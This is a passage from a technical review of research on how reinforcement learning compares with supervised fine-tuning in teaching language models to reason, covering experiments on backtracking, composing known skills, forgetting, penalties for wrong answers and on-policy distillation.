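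*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) made these habits more or less common in distilled models by adding or subtracting a vector, and tested this on 50 new tasks. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a vector exists before distillation. They had Llama-3.1-8B read the traces of its distilled version and averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted its overall average activation to get a vector derived entirely from the base model's activations.

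Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "Wait" and "Hmm" more often, about as effectively as a vector from the distilled model's own activations. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. The base model's vector did not directly favour the word "Wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the distilled model has learned to use.

This result falls between "when" and "how", because the base model had the representation and distillation connected it to a new behaviour. That would also explain why steering the Llama base model recovered nothing in Venhoff and colleagues' final experiment. However, the evidence comes from one model and a count of two words. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, and the direction was active in plenty of text with no backtracking.

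Some base models do backtrack without help. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same RL set-up on the Countdown number puzzle. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before RL, Qwen checked its results and backtracked far more often than Llama, and training increased both habits. Llama rarely did either at any point in the run.

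To test whether this caused the difference, the team first fine-tuned Llama on puzzle solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained backtracking and other strategies. After RL, Llama reached about Qwen's level. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they used the same strategies. Filler text of the same length did not help, and Llama stayed at 30% to 35%.

This is good evidence that RL amplifies habits already in the base model, and that a little SFT can supply them when they are missing. The SFT can hardly have taught much arithmetic, since training on wrong solutions worked as well as training on right ones. When the examples included all the strategies, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced planning through subgoals and working backwards from the target.

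The habits can also come from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on web pages about mathematics selected to contain more of these habits, after which RL again brought it up to Qwen's level. So how much RL can improve a model depends partly on its pretraining text, and Qwen's isn't public.

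## Small models whose training data are fully known

Few people can check all the data a released language model was trained on. If an RL-trained model uses a method that its base model never used in 256 attempts, the method may be new, or the base model may have learned it in pretraining and use it very rarely. Researchers can tell these apart by inventing a task and controlling every example of it in the model's training data. In such experiments, RL has taught models new combinations of known steps and, in one case, shortcuts that were not in the pretraining data. RL has nearly always needed a starting model that could already solve some of the training problems.

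### Choosing between two known methods

*Select and Improve* tests whether RL can take a model beyond the solution methods it learned from SFT. The task is arithmetic modulo 11, which uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and replaces each result with its remainder after division by 11. Each problem represents the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't rely on ordinary arithmetic.

An evaluation problem gives the starting number and asks for the result. For example, a problem modulo 11 might start with 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. Forward reasoning takes the steps in order: 7 + 3 = 10, then 10 + 10 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 9, then 9 × 4 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 3.

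An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number. Suppose the same three steps, modulo 11, turned an unknown number into 3. Backward reasoning undoes the steps in reverse order. The last step multiplied by 4, and multiplying by 3 undoes it because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. This gives 3 × 3 = 9. Undoing the addition of 10 gives 9 − 10 = −1, which is equivalent to 10 modulo 11. Undoing the addition of 3 then gives the starting number, 10 − 3 = 7.

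Either method can solve either kind of problem, but the mismatched one is clumsier. Solving the inversion problem with forward reasoning requires carrying the unknown through every step to get 4x + 8 = 3, then solving that equation.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 problems with two to five steps, one with only forward solutions, one with only backward solutions, and one with a random mixture. All three scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The single-method models solved nearly all the problems suited to their method and about 55% to 65% of the others, while the mixed model used either method at random. The researchers then used GRPO to train each model on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems, in percent.

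| Solutions in SFT | Evaluation, before RL | After RL | Inversion, before RL | After RL | All, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Mixed | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 | 47.0 | 95.7 |

Within about 40 training steps, the mixed model learned which method suited which kind of problem. It then kept getting better at carrying the methods out. The backward-only model improved greatly on inversion problems, but neither single-method model improved on problems that didn't suit its method. On those, both models did little better than the 9% expected from random guessing, before and after RL.

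The difficulty of the RL problems also mattered. When they had only two to five steps, the mixed model reached just 60.0% on the longer problems, and the single-method models got slightly worse.

RL did have right answers to reward on the mismatched problems. At a success rate of 11%, about 61% of groups of 8 answers contain at least one right answer. But most of these right answers must have been lucky guesses, so rewarding them didn't favour any method that works.

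In another test, evaluation problems made up 90% of the RL training set, and the share of forward solutions rose to match. The researchers suggest that backtracking could have increased in models such as DeepSeek-R1 for a similar reason. This explanation fits Venhoff and colleagues' view of RL.

No run produced a new method, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that RL cannot invent one. The experiment uses SFT as a stand-in for pretraining, but Qwen had almost certainly already seen equations solved in both directions. Twenty passes over solutions in one direction probably made the other very unlikely, and a KL penalty then kept the model close to that starting point during RL. RL may therefore have failed to recover a method that SFT had suppressed, rather than failed to invent a new one.

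### Combining two known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked whether RL can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of characters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate characters and func_15 puts quotation marks around each character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b».

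Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately, through SFT on its own correct solutions. The team then trained two copies of this model on pairs of functions. One copy was trained with GRPO and the other with rejection fine-tuning, which is more SFT on the model's own correct answers. They trained a third copy with RL on single functions only, and tested all three on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

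RL on pairs gave 64% accuracy on new pairs, 27% on chains of three and about 15% on chains of four. Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems gave 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three. RL on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90%, but left it below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. So in this experiment the model needed both RL and problems that required composition to learn composition.

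RL on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On chains of three functions, the other models ignored the nesting in more than half of their answers and misread it in more than a third. The model trained with RL on pairs never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong. So some of its fall in accuracy on longer chains comes from the multiplicative barrier.

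RL's lead on pairs shrank with more attempts, as in the crossing curves Yue and colleagues found on maths benchmarks. On chains of five, its lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because their base models could already solve most of the test problems.

The skill also carried over to the Countdown number puzzle, although no model was trained on it with RL. A model that had learned Countdown's basic operations solved 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not Countdown's operations failed completely.

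It's less clear that composition was new to the model. Llama's pretraining included a lot of computer code, where nested function calls are common. SFT on single functions may have taught it to ignore nesting, in which case RL partly restored an old ability. The model also solved about 5% of chains of three functions before RL on pairs, so RL had some correct answers to reward.

### How many successes RL needs

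In *Select and Improve*, by contrast, RL could not teach composition unless SFT had included some composed problems. *Primitives and Paths* tests whether the starting success rate explains the conflict. Its task has two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451.

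Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly. Some copies also trained on 100 or 300 chains that mixed the two. The table shows percent accuracy on new chains before and after the same RL training.

| Model | No chains in SFT | 100 chains | 300 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

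When SFT included no chains, all three models failed every test problem in all 64 attempts. RL then improved Gemma but not the two Qwen models. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. RL can evidently work from very few initial successes, and a test set can miss them.

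This supports the idea that the conflict comes from how often GRPO's groups are all wrong. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A model first trained with SFT on composed examples started at about 40%, and RL raised it to about 50% with half as many training tokens.

Mastery of the separate skills was not sufficient and, judging by tests of each skill alone, not necessary either. Some models in *Primitives and Paths* were trained on the second operation only inside chains. They could hardly ever perform it alone, but with 300 chains in SFT, RL raised their accuracy on whole problems from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Tests of isolated skills can therefore miss a skill that a model can use in context, which makes it harder to tell what the starting model lacked.

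*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but RL on individual skills did not reliably teach models to combine them.

### Controlling pretraining itself

All these experiments began with a released model. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) instead pretrained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes right final answers reached by luck.

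They then applied RL to problems of different lengths. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before when the training problems are just beyond what pretraining covered, and otherwise mostly makes existing skills more reliable. This would mean that Yue and colleagues got their result because they tested on familiar kinds of problem.

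The team also compared RL with more next-token training on the 11-to-14-operation problems, using the same amount of computation. Devoting most of the computation to next-token training gave the best results on problems of that length, while devoting most of it to RL worked better for the longest problems. If this holds more widely, supervised training is the more efficient way to learn problems like those in the training set, and RL is better for going beyond them.

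Pretraining also had to include the basics. In another experiment, the pretraining data included one kind of story only in two-operation problems. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL could not teach the models to solve longer problems with that kind of story. At 1%, RL worked on those with up to 20 operations. That 1% is still 100 million of the 10 billion tokens.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) brought this approach closer to real mathematics. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens from a public collection, about a fifth of it mathematics, and tried RL and SFT on versions saved during pretraining. On the version saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%. These results exclude some early runs that failed to improve.

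RL applied directly to a saved version of the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing others have blamed on RL comes from the SFT before it. Earlier SFT can't explain all of the narrowing, because Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake RL models that had no SFT stage. A test that stops at 32 attempts could miss a base model that overtakes only with more attempts.

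SFT's results depended on how many solutions it trained on. It fell behind RL on pass@1 with one solution per problem, but beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32 with about 23. Direct RL was less effective than SFT on the harder MATH problems until the team added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining. RL then matched SFT. A model four times as large, pretrained on the original text, scored higher but gained no more from RL than the smaller one.

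### Shortcuts that pretraining did not contain

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the best evidence from a controlled experiment that RL can build something new in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small transformer on a puzzle whose rules replace certain strings with single letters, or the reverse. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps, such as "bae" to "bc".

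During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter. It earned a reward if its steps were in the right format and led to the right letter, whether or not each step followed the rules. Answers could be at most 256 tokens long, which was too short to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts by merging steps, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a". Other shortcuts carried out two unrelated steps at once. Merged steps started to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end of training, most of the merged steps the model used were ones it had found earlier.

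With only 20 letters to choose from, lucky guesses would be common, so the researchers checked every step against the rules. They found that a growing share of RL's shortcuts were valid. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and most of its shortcuts broke the rules. Rejection fine-tuning copies every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones, while GRPO also discourages steps that are more common in failed answers.

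RL found many shortcuts only if the pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row. A control model trained on about as many reductions, but with fewer in succession, found far fewer shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RL builds procedures from ingredients provided by pretraining.

With a higher length limit, the base model might have solved many of the hard problems one step at a time, so we can't conclude from its zero score that it was incapable of solving them. But the merged steps were absent from pretraining, and they are probably the clearest example so far of RL producing new combinations of old skills.

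The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, using invented names for the logical operations. SFT taught the model to remove one operation at a time. At four levels of difficulty where this takes too long, the SFT model rarely solved a circuit, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut.

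In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that neither SFT nor RL had required, so it had learned more than a list of rewarded strings. However, Qwen's pretraining almost certainly included Boolean algebra, so with this larger model it is again uncertain what was new.

### RL against the best demonstrations

Another way to test RL is to compare it with SFT on ideal solutions. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models that read and write only images. The question is a picture of text, and the model adds each step of its solution by drawing a new version of the picture.

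On word problems, GRPO raised a 130-million-parameter model's score from 23.7% to 84.6%. SFT with the same amount of compute reached at most 39.0%, even when it used the most direct solutions. But another model of this size in the study reached 78.6% through supervised training alone, so RL's advantage here may lie more in learning faster than in reaching scores that SFT can't.

Chu and colleagues started with models that had learned four tasks combining text and pictures from solutions with detours, such as marking a wrong region and then correcting it. They trained these models further on either the models' own successful solutions or ideal ones. They call training on the models' own solutions RL, although it is rejection fine-tuning, which was the supervised baseline in the string and letter puzzles.

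In the larger model, training on its own successes gave better results on all four tasks, for example 73.2% against 61.0% on one that involves calculating and then painting a region. The test required the shortest possible solution, so the model had learned to drop the detours. On three of the tasks, half of the original examples had no detour, so the model may again have been choosing the better of two methods it already knew. The result also fits Hou and colleagues' finding that text close to a model's own can be better training material than a stronger model's solutions.

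### What carries over to larger models

Models of any size should need some initial success, because this requirement follows from how GRPO works. Larger models probably meet it more often, since broad pretraining gives them at least a small chance of combining most familiar skills. The exact thresholds, such as 100 composed examples or 1% of pretraining, are unlikely to apply to them.

Practice at composition also helps larger models on real mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of maths problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. A 4B model trained with RL on these pairs solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These models could already solve many of the chains, so the gains may come mostly from greater reliability.

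There is less evidence that RL can teach completely new strategies. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), RL raised the success rate on some unseen combinations of skills in invented programming tasks from near zero to between 60% and 70%. The rate stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different solution, as it mostly did in the maths tests of *OMEGA*. The programming skills may have been easier to combine because the model could join two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

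These failures may be partly due to short training. *Select and Improve* ran RL for at most 1,000 steps and *Primitives and Paths* for 150, while the shortcuts in the letter puzzle took thousands of iterations to become common. The small tasks can also be solved in only a few ways, and SFT can easily push a model into using just one. A large model starts with many more methods, which gives RL more to choose from and makes it harder to show that a method seen after RL is new.

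## Which part of RL makes the difference

In RL, unlike SFT, the model trains on fresh samples of its own, the reward depends only on the final answer, and text that leads to a wrong answer is penalized. Several teams have changed these features one at a time. The evidence is strongest for the role of fresh samples, mainly as the reason RL does less damage to other abilities. Penalties for wrong answers mostly help keep solutions varied. The outcome reward seems to matter most for finding good solutions, which another model can then learn much faster.

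### RL's Razor

A model can answer the same problems correctly in many different ways. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL tends to find a way that stays close to the base model in KL divergence, and that this is why it forgets less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on six other benchmarks hardly changed. SFT models could roughly match them on the new task but lost more on the other benchmarks, most of all when the task was maths. The two methods' learning rates overlapped, so this comparison largely avoids the fiftyfold gap in learning rates that weakens several others.

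To study the cause, the team built a toy task whose ideal solution they could calculate. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The team first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

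Suppose a network is shown a picture of a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. It answers 4 with 40% probability, each other even digit with 10%, and an odd digit with 20%. The closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd digits and scales up the rest, which gives 50% for 4 and 12.5% for each other even digit. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Always answering 0 is just as correct, but its divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30.

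RL rewarded the network for answering with any digit of the right parity. SFT that taught it to call every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 caused more forgetting than RL, but SFT on the always-correct labels closest to the network's original outputs caused less. Across all the methods, KL divergence from the original network on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

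The team's proof that RL stays close uses the same idea of dropping the wrong answers. If a model $p$ is right with probability $P$, keeping only its correct answers gives

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{P} \;\text{ for correct } y, \qquad \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln P$$

Of all the distributions that are always right, $q$ is the closest to $p$. Each policy-gradient step moves the model towards $q$, and under idealised conditions the steps end at the closest fully correct model that the network can represent. In this ideal case, the correct solutions keep their original proportions. The counts of distinct solutions showed that real RL runs lose variety, so they don't quite follow the theory.

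Even if the theory is right, it explains why RL beats supervised fine-tuning outside mathematics but not why it would score higher in mathematics, since many different solutions could score equally well on the training task.

Shenfeld and his co-authors then asked whether the benefit came from the model's own samples or from the penalties for wrong answers. They compared four methods on the science task:

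| Source of the text | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | RL with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers |

The two methods in the top row gave similar results, and so did the two in the bottom row. Training on the model's own samples preserved more of its earlier abilities and changed it less, as measured by KL divergence, while the penalties made little difference.

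### SFT on a model's own correct answers

RL with rewards of 1 and 0 looks a lot like SFT, and mathematically it nearly is. Wrong answers drop out of the policy gradient, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = p(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\; y \text{ correct}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's success rate on problem $x$. The expectation on the right is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers. The only difference is the weight $p(x)$. Plain RL therefore learns little from problems the model rarely solves, while SFT with one correct answer per problem counts them all equally.

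This holds only for the first update, because SFT usually keeps training on the old answers after the model has changed. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by training Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown puzzle. SFT on correct answers from the starting model caused more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. Lowering the SFT learning rate tenfold reduced the forgetting, but the model then never reached the same score on the new task, even with more epochs.

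Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed much of the forgetting, so SFT can get a good part of RL's benefit without resampling at every step. GRPO did about as well without its KL penalty in most of the tests, so the penalty was not the main cause of that benefit.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows that fine-tuning a model on its own old samples can make it worse. The lab had Qwen3-32B answer a set of chat prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on the unfiltered answers. On average there was nothing to learn, because the answers came from the model's own distribution, yet its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the full distribution by chance, so training on it shifts the model a little. The remaining samples then no longer match the model's current distribution, and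 the errors build up.

Chen and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises $\text{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. This divergence is large when the trained model is unlikely to write text that $\pi^*$ would write. RL with a KL penalty minimises $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, which is large when the trained model writes text that $\pi^*$ wouldn't.

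A simulation of this used one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single curve, SFT lost slightly less of the overlap with old knowledge (64%) than RL did (70%). When the model had a separate curve for each, SFT lost 12% and RL lost very little. The second case is more realistic because language models store many kinds of knowledge, but they are far more complex than two bell curves.

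### Penalties for wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated two parts of RL: rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each part alone on 7,500 MATH problems, with 8 rollouts per problem. In both cases, the model kept generating new samples. The last row of the table combines the two parts but gives the rewards a tenth of the weight of the penalties.

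| Training | MATH, pass@1 | pass@256 | AIME25, pass@1 | pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, rewards at one-tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

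Training only on wrong answers raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, although it never reinforced a correct answer. It also kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level. Training only on right answers also produced most of the pass@1 gain, but it lowered pass@256 on all three tests. The AIME25 differences at 256 attempts amount to a few problems out of 30, but the drop in pass@256 on MATH after training only on right answers, from 96.9% to 91.2%, is too large to attribute to chance.

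The contrast is odd because the two objectives are the same in theory. The chances of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. With unlimited fresh samples, both versions would take identical steps. The difference must come from the practical limits of training, which uses only 8 samples per problem and makes several updates on each batch.

When the model always solves a problem, training only on right answers still makes the 8 sampled solutions more likely and other correct solutions less likely. Training only on wrong answers skips the problem because there are none to train on, and GRPO skips it because every advantage is zero. Training only on right answers therefore causes more overtraining than GRPO does, and this overtraining seems to lower pass@k in long RL runs.

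Zhu and colleagues also worked out what happens to single tokens. When training penalises a sampled token $y$, the logits change in proportion to

$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y) \;\text{ for } y, \qquad +\pi_y\,\pi_v \;\text{ for every other token } v$$

Suppose a wrong answer used a token with a probability of 60%, and the alternatives had 30% and 10%. Penalizing that token changes the three logits by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, so the likelier alternative gains more. Rewarding the 30% token instead would raise its logit by 0.21 and lower the other two, even if the 10% token also led to a correct solution. Penalties therefore redistribute probability according to the probabilities the model already assigned to the alternatives, which fits the elicitation view.

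A test with Qwen3-4B supports the same conclusion. The model scores 94.5% on MATH in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off to see which methods would bring out that existing ability. Penalties alone raised its score to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, while training on right answers alone brought no improvement. They think training on right answers reinforced the model's usual way of answering and made the better one less likely.

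Penalties alone are not enough for long training runs, though. After hundreds of steps, the model trained only on its wrong answers got worse, while the version that also received weak rewards for correct answers did not. All the models came from the Qwen family, whose strong existing skills may make them unusually easy to improve by ruling out mistakes.

Imitating wrong answers can also help, as it did in Hou and colleagues' experiments. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), Qwen2.5-14B improved a great deal after fine-tuning on 19,000 reasoning traces from R1 that all ended in wrong answers. It finished 5% to 10% behind a copy trained on correct traces for the same problems. This is consistent with penalties helping, because the traces came from a stronger model, whose failed attempts still contain useful steps.

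### A teacher's grade instead of the outcome reward

On-policy distillation keeps the model's own samples but replaces the outcome reward. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model grades every token of it with

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a 10% chance and the teacher would have given it 50%, the reward is +1.61. If the teacher would have given it 1%, the reward is −2.30. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) both describe this as RL with a reward from the teacher. The student gets feedback on each token, as in SFT, but on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes.

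Thinking Machines Lab started with a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that scored 60% on AIME24 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab extrapolates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach that score. Qwen's developers had earlier reported that on-policy distillation also beat RL from comparable starting points. RL reached 67.6% on AIME24 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

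The outcome reward is evidently not essential once a good teacher exists, but someone has to train that teacher. The lab's most useful experiment examined what RL contributes at that stage. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. The lab concludes that RL uses most of its computing power to search for a good strategy, which is quick to learn once found.

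In another run, the student trained on its own answers to a single problem about a limit and came close to the teacher's AIME24 score. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so most of what RL had added was probably a general way of working through problems. However, the teacher graded 5,120 answers token by token, which gave the student far more information than one worked solution would.

Poor feedback can undo the benefits of training a model on its own text. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used each model as its own teacher by giving the teacher copy extra information, such as the solution to the problem. Across five thinking models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families, this lowered accuracy on competition maths by up to 17% in relative terms. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* finds that a teacher's guidance becomes less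 reliable as the student's answer goes on.

### Learning to leave a dead end

Polished solutions leave out the failed attempts. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that this can matter enormously in a simple model of reasoning, where solving a problem means finding a path through a graph:

```
                 ┌── o ≡≡≡ o ─── o ≡≡≡ o ─── leaf 1
start ──▶ fork ──┼── o ≡≡≡ o ─── o ≡≡≡ o ─── leaf 2 (target)
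                 └── o ≡≡≡ o ─── o ≡≡≡ o ─── leaf 3
```

The triple lines stand for parallel edges between two nodes. In general there are $W$ branches, each with $K$ such pairs of nodes and $L$ parallel edges per pair. The model chooses its next edge using only the edge it last crossed and the direction it was going. It has no information about which branch holds the target, so it often enters a wrong one and has to come back. Before post-training, it picks at random among the edges at each node.

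SFT trains the model on shortest paths from the start to a leaf. These paths only go forward, so the model learns to go forward every time, while its choices on the way back stay random. With five parallel edges, a retreating model continues in the right direction with probability 5/6 at one node of a pair and 1/6 at the other. Its chance of getting past one pair is 5/36, and past three pairs in a row about 1 in 370. Whenever it turns around by mistake, it walks all the way to the dead end and has to start again. Wei and Kim show that the expected length of the search grows like $WL^K$.

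The RL version gets a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for every step. Its own rollouts run into dead ends, and it takes longer to reach the target if it turns back towards a dead end while retreating, so training favours a steady retreat. The signal can be misleading at first, because a model facing backwards in the middle of a branch may only have turned around by accident, but this problem fades as the forward moves become reliable. The expected length then grows only like $WK$. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 pairs per branch and 5 parallel edges, the length settled at 900 steps, whereas $WL^K$ is about 460 billion.

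The step penalty is essential because without it, or some other limit on length, every walk would eventually reach the target and earn the same reward. A simple memory also helps the SFT model. If a program stops it from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, its search grows only like $WKL$.

SFT can also teach a model to backtrack. Wei and Kim prove that a fresh model trained on the RL model's paths, including the wrong turns, becomes just as efficient. Their proof of RL's advantage therefore applies to SFT on clean solutions, and can't explain why a model trained on long reasoning traces, which contain plenty of backtracking, would trail RL. It does fit the Countdown experiments, in which Llama improved much more under RL after a little SFT on examples that included backtracking. In Wei and Kim's proof, the pretrained model could already make every backward move, so even the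 exponential gain is a gain in reliability.

### When the final answer can teach the steps

An outcome reward doesn't identify which steps were right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when it can still teach a model to combine skills correctly. Their model has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each of $S$ steps. For each skill and step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

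$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{the model chooses this skill here})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{it chooses another skill here})}$$

The expected change in the skill's logit is proportional to $1 - 1/\rho$. RL therefore reinforces a skill only if choosing it makes success more likely, given the model's current behavior at the other steps. If the correct skill has at least a fixed advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of $S$ rather than exponentially.

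Such an advantage exists when partly correct work is better than none. For example, if every wrong step leaves a 50% chance of still reaching the right answer, the ratio for the correct skill is at least 2, however long the solution is. Parity is the opposite extreme. The task is to multiply together a hidden subset of numbers that are each +1 or −1, and even a nearly correct subset gives the right answer only half the time, the same as a random guess. With 20 numbers, the ratio for a correct choice exceeds 1 by only about 1/500,000, which makes learning impractically slow. Mathematics problems are probably closer to the first case, but nobody has measured the ratio in a real language model.

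The base model can also determine the outcome of RL, even when it has every skill. Suppose a problem takes two steps, each using skill A or skill B. Using A twice is always right, using B twice is right for half the problems, and mixing them is always wrong. If the model uses A with probability $p$ at each step, then starting with A succeeds with probability $p$, and starting with B succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. Starting with A is more likely to succeed only if $p$ is above 1/3.

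Barzilai and colleagues prove that RL reaches 100% accuracy when the model starts above this threshold and gets stuck at 50% when it starts below. At $p = 0.3$, 9% of the samples use the perfect method, but RL still trains the model to stop using it. A few early successes are therefore not enough. The right method must also earn more reward than the alternatives while the model is still bad at carrying it out, which may be another reason why experiments on composition give conflicting results.

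The result about the square of $S$ counts only updates, so it leaves out the failed attempts between them. In the theory, the model trains only on correct answers and resamples until it gets one. If it picks the right skill half the time and recovers from half its mistakes, it solves a 20-step problem about once in 315 attempts and a 40-step problem about once in 100,000. The theory also assumes a fixed set of skills, so it can't show whether RL could create a new one.

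### The best-supported ingredient and the missing experiment

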